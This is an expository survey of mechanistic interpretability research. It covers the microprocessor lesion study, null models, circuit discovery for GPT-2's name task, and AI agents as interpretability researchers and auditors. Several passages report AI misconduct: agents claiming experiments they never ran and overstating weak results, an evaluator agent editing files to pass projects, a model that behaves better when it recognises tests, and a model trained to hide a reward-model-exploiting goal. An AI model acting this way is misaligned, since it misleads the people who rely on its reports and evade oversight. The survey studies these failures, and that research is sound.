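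Practical methods involve similar compromises. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues show that this procedure guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. Researchers can also translate some of the hard problems into logic puzzles for SAT solvers, programs that often solve large puzzles quickly but can take extremely long on others.

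The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. The one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict suggest that some functions are concentrated enough to find. The proofs also apply only to networks made entirely of ordinary units. Language models contain blocks of these units as well as attention heads, so their worst case is probably no easier. Nobody has shown how hard the typical case is.

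In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved a similar result for explaining mental abilities by the brain's neural circuits. They found that the difficulty would remain even if neuroscientists overcame every practical obstacle. Researchers who study artificial networks have already overcome many of those obstacles, so they are the first to face this difficulty.

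## The microprocessor test: complete access without understanding

Neuroscientists can test how much complete access would help them by trying their methods on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. They recorded all its transistors (tiny switches), disabled them one at a time, and analysed the data as if it came from a brain. Many of the results looked like results from real brains, but even together they came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

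### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

The Visual6502 team had stripped the casing from several chips with acid and photographed the silicon. The team mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections, partly with software and partly by hand, accurately enough to simulate the chip running the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the recordings show the games starting up. Otherwise, access was as complete as in an artificial network. The researchers could read or change any transistor, and repeating a run always gave the same result.

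Jonas and Kording chose the chip because, unlike anything in biology, "we understand it on every level", as Jonas explains in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and starts again. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The part that adds is made of one-digit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each analysis by whether it led towards this description.

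They first used a clustering algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type stored values, and others mostly inverted signals. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the types actually reflected a mixture of local and global wiring patterns. Unlike the roundworm's wiring diagram, which left out too much, the chip's was complete enough to run Donkey Kong, but they still had no method for getting from the diagram to an explanation.

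They then treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular angles. None of the five transistors the researchers show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as did the picture. An automatic description such as "active when the screen is dark" could score well on such a transistor, because the scoring used for GPT-2's neurons is based on this kind of prediction.

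Looking at many transistors together did not help much more. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, as they might be if the transistors worked independently, but shuffling the data to remove any coordination completely changed the patterns across the whole group. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across groups in neural tissue, and they often take it as a clue to how neurons interact, although very simple interactions produce it in the chip.

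Averaging the activity within regions of the chip gave rhythms that differed from region to region, much like brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. The method correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results. In Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

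The last analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but the researchers recognised them only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare with. They had also set the number of patterns by hand, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results.

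### Donkey Kong transistors

The lesion experiment gave the most misleading results. The researchers forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the damaged chip gets wrong. No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. But a neuroscientist who found 186 cells that were each necessary for only one behaviour might conclude that each cell was specialised for that behaviour.

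Suppose the damage stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the lowest binary digit. The adder still gets 2 + 1 right, because 10 + 01 = 11 needs no carry. But it gets 0 for 1 + 1, because 01 + 01 gives 00 instead of 10 without the carry. If Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 while starting up and the other games don't, this damage will stop only Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game that needs the same sum would move the transistor from the second row of the table to the third, though nothing about the chip would have changed. The first row is just as unreliable, since a transistor that a game needs only after its first frame would count as having no effect.

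An AI agent with this simulator could repeat the experiment on a thousand games and then start on the 6,158,295 pairs of transistors. Every run would work as intended, and anyone could replicate the results exactly. The agent could also easily check that a transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong by disabling it and running the game again. But no number of reruns would show that a transistor can be necessary for Donkey Kong without being specialised for it. An agent that confused the two would repeat the mistake throughout its experiments, and the number of consistent results might make the mistake more convincing.

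More data could still help an agent that analysed it differently. If the chip were tested on a thousand games, transistors whose loss stopped the same games would probably be working together, which would be a clue to the chip's modules. But someone would first have to think of looking for modules. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They also think they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip ran and made it repeat a single operation.

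Researchers who study language models already have some of that control. The Colosseum and Louvre sentences differ only in the landmark, so patching between them isolates one piece of information better than comparing two whole games does. Patching still does not isolate a single operation, because recalling a city may take many operations.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, they work in parallel, and evolution shaped them over a very long time, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Most of these differences make a brain harder to analyse.

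Trained networks differ from the chip in two ways that affect lesion studies. Donkey Kong's instructions are stored in the game's memory, outside the processor, so no part of the processor could have been devoted to that game. A language model has no separate program and stores information about the Colosseum in its weights, so some part of it could be specialised for landmarks. Networks also tolerate damage far better. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 per cent of cases, while removing a single attention head from GPT-2 small usually changes very little. A lesion in a network is therefore more likely to make an important part look dispensable.

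Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an approach that would work for the chip: work out what each module does, then use the wiring to see how the modules fit together. Nobody knows whether brains or trained networks have modules that fit together so neatly. A network's designers choose its layers and attention heads, but not what each one learns to do.

The more constructive reply is to use chips to improve the methods. Jonas and Kording propose that neuroscientists try new methods on a processor before trusting them on a brain. Automated researchers could use the same test. Checking whether an explanation is right usually takes a lot of work, but a chip's design is known, so software could score an agent on how many adders and registers it identifies. The test would have to use an unfamiliar chip, because language models' training data probably includes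 descriptions of the 6502. An agent could also get better at analyzing chips without getting any better at analyzing networks.

### Running the same analysis on a random network

When researchers don't know the correct answer, they can at least compare their results with those from a null model, a system built without the property they hope to find. If they find the property there too, the original result is weak evidence. For interpretability, an obvious null model is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

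Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this control on sparse autoencoders. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The resulting networks are useless at predicting text. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised networks, then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and use the descriptions to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a set of excerpts.

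In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained one. The test was not simply too easy, because the score fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, on one-layer language models and on chess, in which trained networks did clearly better.

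A random network can have describable features because it still responds fairly consistently to a word such as "piano". An autoencoder can find that response, and "the word piano" then describes it accurately. But the description reflects a regularity in the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify structure already present in language, but leave the exact mechanism open.

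Trained and randomised networks did differ in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy of this spread is 0 bits if a feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in randomised networks. Entropy can't replace the description score, because features of pure noise also have high entropy.

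An automated research loop could include this control by running every analysis on the real network and on several randomised copies. If *n* is the number of results from the randomised copies and *b* is the number of those at least as good as the real one, then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *n*)

estimates how often a network that had learned nothing would do as well. Suppose an agent's description of a feature scores 0.80, and 40 of 99 descriptions from randomised networks score at least as high. Then *p* is 41/100, and the score is no evidence that the feature came from training. If none of the 99 scores as high, *p* is 1/100. An agent that tests many features needs a stricter threshold, because a few will reach a *p* this low by chance.

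A randomised copy of a network is easy to make, but training an autoencoder on it takes as much compute as training one on the original, so an agent would probably reuse a few copies. Neuroscientists can't scramble a mouse's synapses and leave everything else in place, but they can shuffle their recordings, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip's. That example also shows the limits of null models. The chip's activity differed greatly from the shuffled version, so the coordination was real, but finding it did not explain how the chip worked.

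The right null model depends on the claim. Comparison with a randomly weighted network tests whether a result depends on training. To test whether a particular set of attention heads matters, an agent should compare it with random sets of the same size.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation can beat every null model even when other explanations fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these competing explanations in a network small enough to search almost completely. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The monkey's left-or-right rule for cups and keys was an example of XOR.

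There is more than one way to compute XOR of two inputs, *a* and *b*. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1, and answer 1 if either is true.

| *a*, *b* | At least one | Both | Only *a* | Only *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
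| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can't tell from a network's outputs which method it uses, so they look for the intermediate steps inside it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

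They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could correspond to the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This test is stricter than the ones most explanations of language models have to pass, but it still did not narrow the two candidates to one.

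When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few cases on which to test an explanation. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more than four things, so each part may have fewer plausible explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

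They also ask whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. An explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model is reasoning about how to deceive its users, because one explanation might include that reasoning and another might not.

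The result means that two automated research agents could submit incompatible explanations that both pass every check. A better procedure would require each agent to look for rival explanations and propose an experiment that could distinguish between them. A stricter check could also help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect.

### Two teams with full access change their aims

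The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have had complete access to language models for years, and both have moved away from trying to explain a whole network.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's disappointment with progress on full reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Some of the reasons are familiar. Superposition hides concepts, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders also leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of going away. Meanwhile, models have started to reason at length and use other software, which makes their behaviour harder to explain.

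The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

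Nanda's main example of what works comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind says the hard part is verifying that such a change removes the model's awareness of being tested and doesn't cause the bad behaviour as a side effect.

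The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and trying the simplest method first. Such tasks also suit AI agents, because software can often score the result. The team already counts agents' ability to carry out some investigations among the field's successes. It warns that any such task is still a proxy. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that lies strategically.

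One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from deep discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to break models into interpretable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team changed its priorities largely because the company needs results now. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden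 actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking". Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. The shift is therefore weaker evidence against full understanding than it would be if the team had no time pressure.

Lindsey reports more success with translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not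 directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his work on single neurons. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the others can be, and argues that a whole network may be easier to understand than just the parts people care about. If so, many of the rival explanations that fit a small circuit on its own would fail once they had to fit everything around it. The XOR experiments only partly support this, because the number of explanations fell when a network learned more functions but rose sharply when the network grew.

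## One circuit analysed by hand, by algorithm and by AI agents

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers worked out by hand which attention heads produce that answer, and an algorithm later found some of the same heads in eight minutes. AI agents have since tried to explain what each head does. Several of the ablation studies used this two-name task, so people know the circuit unusually well. That makes it a natural test for automated researchers, but the agents may have already seen the published answers.

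### By hand: 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated sentences like this one from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and scored it 3.56 higher on average. A simple rule gives the answer: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit the researchers found does roughly this.

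They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what a head sends to one destination and leaves its other effects unchanged. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the final scores with its contribution from a sentence about three unrelated people. For three heads, this sharply reduced Mary's lead over John. They then looked for the earlier heads that influence those three, and continued in this way towards the first layers.

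In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back at the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
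| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Look back at "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | Eight others | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The researchers needed separate evidence for each label. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers discovered the backups only when they removed all three name movers and the lead fell by just 5 per cent, an early example of self-repair.

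When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the lead. A harder test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare the resulting leads. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original lead. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that can matter when others are missing. Wang and colleagues also didn't study the blocks of ordinary units, although the model fails the task if all of these blocks after the first are removed.

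Their most persuasive check was to predict how the model would handle new sentences. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

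### By algorithm: deleting connections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several teams had found circuits in much the same way. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided what would count as a part, and then patched until only the necessary parts remained. The ACDC algorithm automates the patching:

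1. Treat the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and a connection wherever one can directly affect another.
2. Start at the output and pick a connection leading into it.
3. Replace what flows along that connection with its value from a sentence about three other people, and run the model.
4. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's.
5. If that distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
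6. Do the same for every other connection into the node, then move back to the next node.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the full model's probability for a word, *q* is the reduced model's, and the sum runs over all words. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the full model gives "Mary" 90 per cent and "John" 10. If cutting a connection changes this to 88 and 12, *D* is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.88) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.12) = 0.002. If it changes to 60 and 40, *D* is 0.226. With a threshold of 0.0575, which the researchers used for the names task, ACDC would delete the first connection and keep the second.

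Each test starts from the graph left by earlier pruning, so many small losses can add up. The order of testing can also affect which connections survive, as it did on one task the researchers studied.

For the names task, ACDC ran on 50 sentences from a single template. In eight minutes on one processor, it returned nine of the model's 144 heads, all among the 26 that people had found. Those nine were enough to do the task, but they left out most of the published circuit, including the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections and recovered the negative name movers, along with many heads that nobody had described.

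People still had to choose ACDC's settings, which greatly affected the results. Conmy and colleagues compared the connections ACDC kept with those in the hand-made circuit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with the settings above, but only 0.59 when set to preserve the right name's lead instead of the whole set of predictions, and 0.54 when it replaced values with zeros. Tracking the lead also hides the negative name movers, because removing them increases the lead, which looks like an improvement.

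Without the hand-made circuit for comparison, it would have been much harder to tell which settings were best. But that circuit is an imperfect reference, since it probably includes some connections that do nothing and omits others that matter.

ACDC also returns only a diagram, and someone still has to work out what the parts do. Newer methods trace circuits of features in larger models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand each circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Anthropic suggested that AI might help people make sense of the circuits.

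### By agent: explaining one head at a time

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each part of a published circuit did. They gave it the circuit's parts and 20 example sentences. For the names task, they gave it 18 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads.

The agent studied each head separately and repeated three steps:

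1. Analyse the results of the previous experiments.
2. Write three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Propose the next experiments, with a reason for each.

The agent had four tools. One showed which earlier words a head was attending to, and another translated a head's output into the words it made more likely. The third ran activation patching on sentences the agent chose. The fourth numbered the tokens so that the agent could use the other tools on the right position. When the agent had finished with every head, Claude sorted the heads into groups with similar functions.

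The agent ran sensible experiments. For head 9.9, a name mover, it tried verbs other than "gave", swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient.

This describes what the head does in the intact model, but it attributes to the head some work that other heads do. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads determine which name head 9.9 avoids, and head 9.9 copies whichever name it then attends to. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily miss the S-inhibition heads' contribution.

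Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published analyses:

| Task | Model | Parts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two names | GPT-2 small | 18 |
| Choose between two names | Pythia-160M | 14 |
| Complete a year later than a given one | GPT-2 small | 12 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 |
| Recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 |

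The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per part. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent came fairly close to the human experts but usually didn't match them fully.

The researchers also gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in a single pass. These explanations did about as well as the agent's, so choosing its own experiments did not consistently help the agent, at least on this measure. The measure compares only final answers, so it does not count whether the agent ruled out an alternative or checked that a description holds for new sentences.

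### When the answer key is wrong or already known

Marking agents against published work assumes the published work is right. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent. That is more often than chance would explain, so the label is partly right, but a judge that treats it as completely right will mark down a more accurate description.

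The box task has a similar problem. The published analysis puts 40 heads in one group that is supposed to fetch the right object. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to the right object 90 per cent of the time, while another did so only 2 per cent of the time.

A model may also have memorised the answers before it starts. When the researchers asked Claude about the names circuit without letting it run any experiments, it correctly listed every name mover, S-inhibition head and induction head by number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have missed the problem. Despite this recall, Claude's explanations were still imperfect.

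Claude could also guess well. It said it didn't know the circuit for the box task, but its description of how such a circuit would have to work broadly matched the published one. Few circuits have been studied this much, and most of those copy or compare something in the prompt, so an agent can get much of a circuit right without evidence.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the agent's experiments. They shuffled each set of results and gave the agent a mixture,

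(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and "John" and "store" 0.1 each, and shuffling moves the 0.8 to "store". With α = 0.7, the agent sees 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 for "Mary" and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 for "store". An agent that recited the published circuit would do as well with these altered numbers as with the real ones.

Accuracy on the names task barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially, both for the agent and for the single pass, so the agent was using the results. At lower noise levels, Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have picked out the real pattern, which recurs in every sentence, whereas shuffling favours a different word each time. The test can't show how much memory helped when the results were clean, because bad data could have led Claude to abandon an answer it remembered correctly.

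### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that does not need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine where each head attends, measure how much the predictions change, and then do the same with the weights that determine what each head passes on. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

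A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which ranges from −1 to 1. A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.5, and one with the distances reversed scores −0.5. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

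| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the check measures something real. On most tasks, groupings that scored higher also agreed better with the published ones, but for the names task in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. The published groups for the colour task scored only 0.02, and that score alone is not enough to tell whether the groups or the check is at fault.

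The check takes little compute. The 18 heads in the names circuit form 153 pairs, so two exchanges per pair on 40 sentences take 12,240 runs, or about two minutes at a hundredth of a second each. But the check tests only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly and then described every group wrongly would get full marks.

### Experiments that never ran

Agents have also misreported their own work. Tan had noted that agents claimed to have run ablations that were not in their code. In late 2025, Bai, Holtzman and Tan described the same problem in *MechEvalAgent*, along with agents that presented checks that altered nothing in the network as proof of cause and effect. They wrote that agents knew words such as "ablation" and "patching" but not what a sound analysis required.

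Bai and colleagues' evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's plan, code and report and reruns the experiments. The agent that reruns them can't see the report, so it can't copy the expected results. They tested the evaluator on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent tried to repeat published work, ten in which an agent explored an open question, and ten done by people.

One agent had to repeat the study of the names circuit. Run on its own, the circuit it found slightly favoured the wrong name, keeping −4.2 per cent of the right name's lead in the full model. The circuit that people found had kept 87 per cent. The agent still reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, possibly because it remembered the published conclusion.

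Other projects had weak or missing checks:

- Validation code only tested whether items appeared on a list, which did not show that the task was valid.
- Removing a supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts.
- An agent calculated its main score from the first 20 examples without saying so. The full set gave 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the shortcut had made its own result look worse.
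- A repository written by people lacked the code for two of the experiments in their paper.

A program can catch many of these errors if it can run the code. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80 per cent of the time, but only about 45 per cent when it could not run code. It usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project, while people spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project.

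Three of the researchers served as reviewers, one per project, so their judgments are not a very firm standard. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it. Stricter instructions made this less common but did not completely stop it.

Both the research agents and the evaluator used Scribe, Goodfire's software that lets agents work in notebooks and records their code and outputs. Such a record is less helpful when an experiment ran correctly but didn't test the claim.

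### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One network reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction so far that were "x". For "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first part detects each "x", and its second averages those detections. Together, the 84 networks have 163 such parts, and what each one does is known from its network's program. Khan and colleagues avoided published circuits, such as the one for the names task, because an agent might remember them.

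Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a hypothesis and then tests it by altering the part. If the test fails, HyVE can try another hypothesis, up to three in all. Finally, it gives each part one of five labels, describes the part's role and explains what the whole network does. Two AI judges scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
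|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label for a part | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Average mark for describing a part | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents' results on the labels are less impressive than they look. The counts suggest that two of the five labels apply only to attention heads and the other three only to blocks of ordinary units. If so, an agent that always guessed the most common label for each kind of part would be right 64 per cent of the time without running an experiment. The descriptions are a better test of the agents, and the best model earned only 59 per cent of the available marks for them.

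The agents had more difficulty testing hypotheses than forming them. In a sample of 17 parts, almost all the hypotheses from the three strongest models followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests more often missed part of the claim. Newer models probably write working code more reliably, which would fix the code failures but not necessarily the incomplete tests.

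Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It explained the whole task correctly about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model. But it altered the network to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Its accuracy on the whole task therefore does not show whether it did the research.

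The last test used a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, and a ten-part circuit for adding three numbers. The analysis of that circuit appeared after the agents' models finished training, so the agents were unlikely to have memorised it. People rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They rated six of GPT-5.4's descriptions correct, three partly correct and one wrong.

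Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one part right and seven wrong. Some parts of the Llama circuit carry signals that match the answer but have little effect on it, and Gemini often treated these signals as causes. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but a good score on small, purpose-built networks evidently doesn't guarantee good work on a real one.

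## AI agents searching for behaviours planted in language models

Khan and colleagues could check their agents' explanations because each small network followed a known program. A full-sized language model has no such program, but researchers can train a particular behaviour into one and see whether someone else finds it. In this "auditing game", the planted behaviour is the ground truth. When misbehaviour arises by itself, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out.

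A laboratory could run the same test on a mouse by teaching it a secret habit, but it would have no untrained copy of that mouse for comparison.

Much later work builds on a game in which players look for a hidden aim that researchers at Anthropic trained into a model. The researchers trained the model on documents about invented research, which described about 50 odd biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One bias was towards recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to write answers that suited these biases, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. A player wins by finding the behaviour or its cause, and doesn't have to explain which parts of the network produce it.

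### Three agents from Anthropic

People can be tested on a given planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can reset the investigator as well as the model it studies. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents and tested each on planted behaviours.

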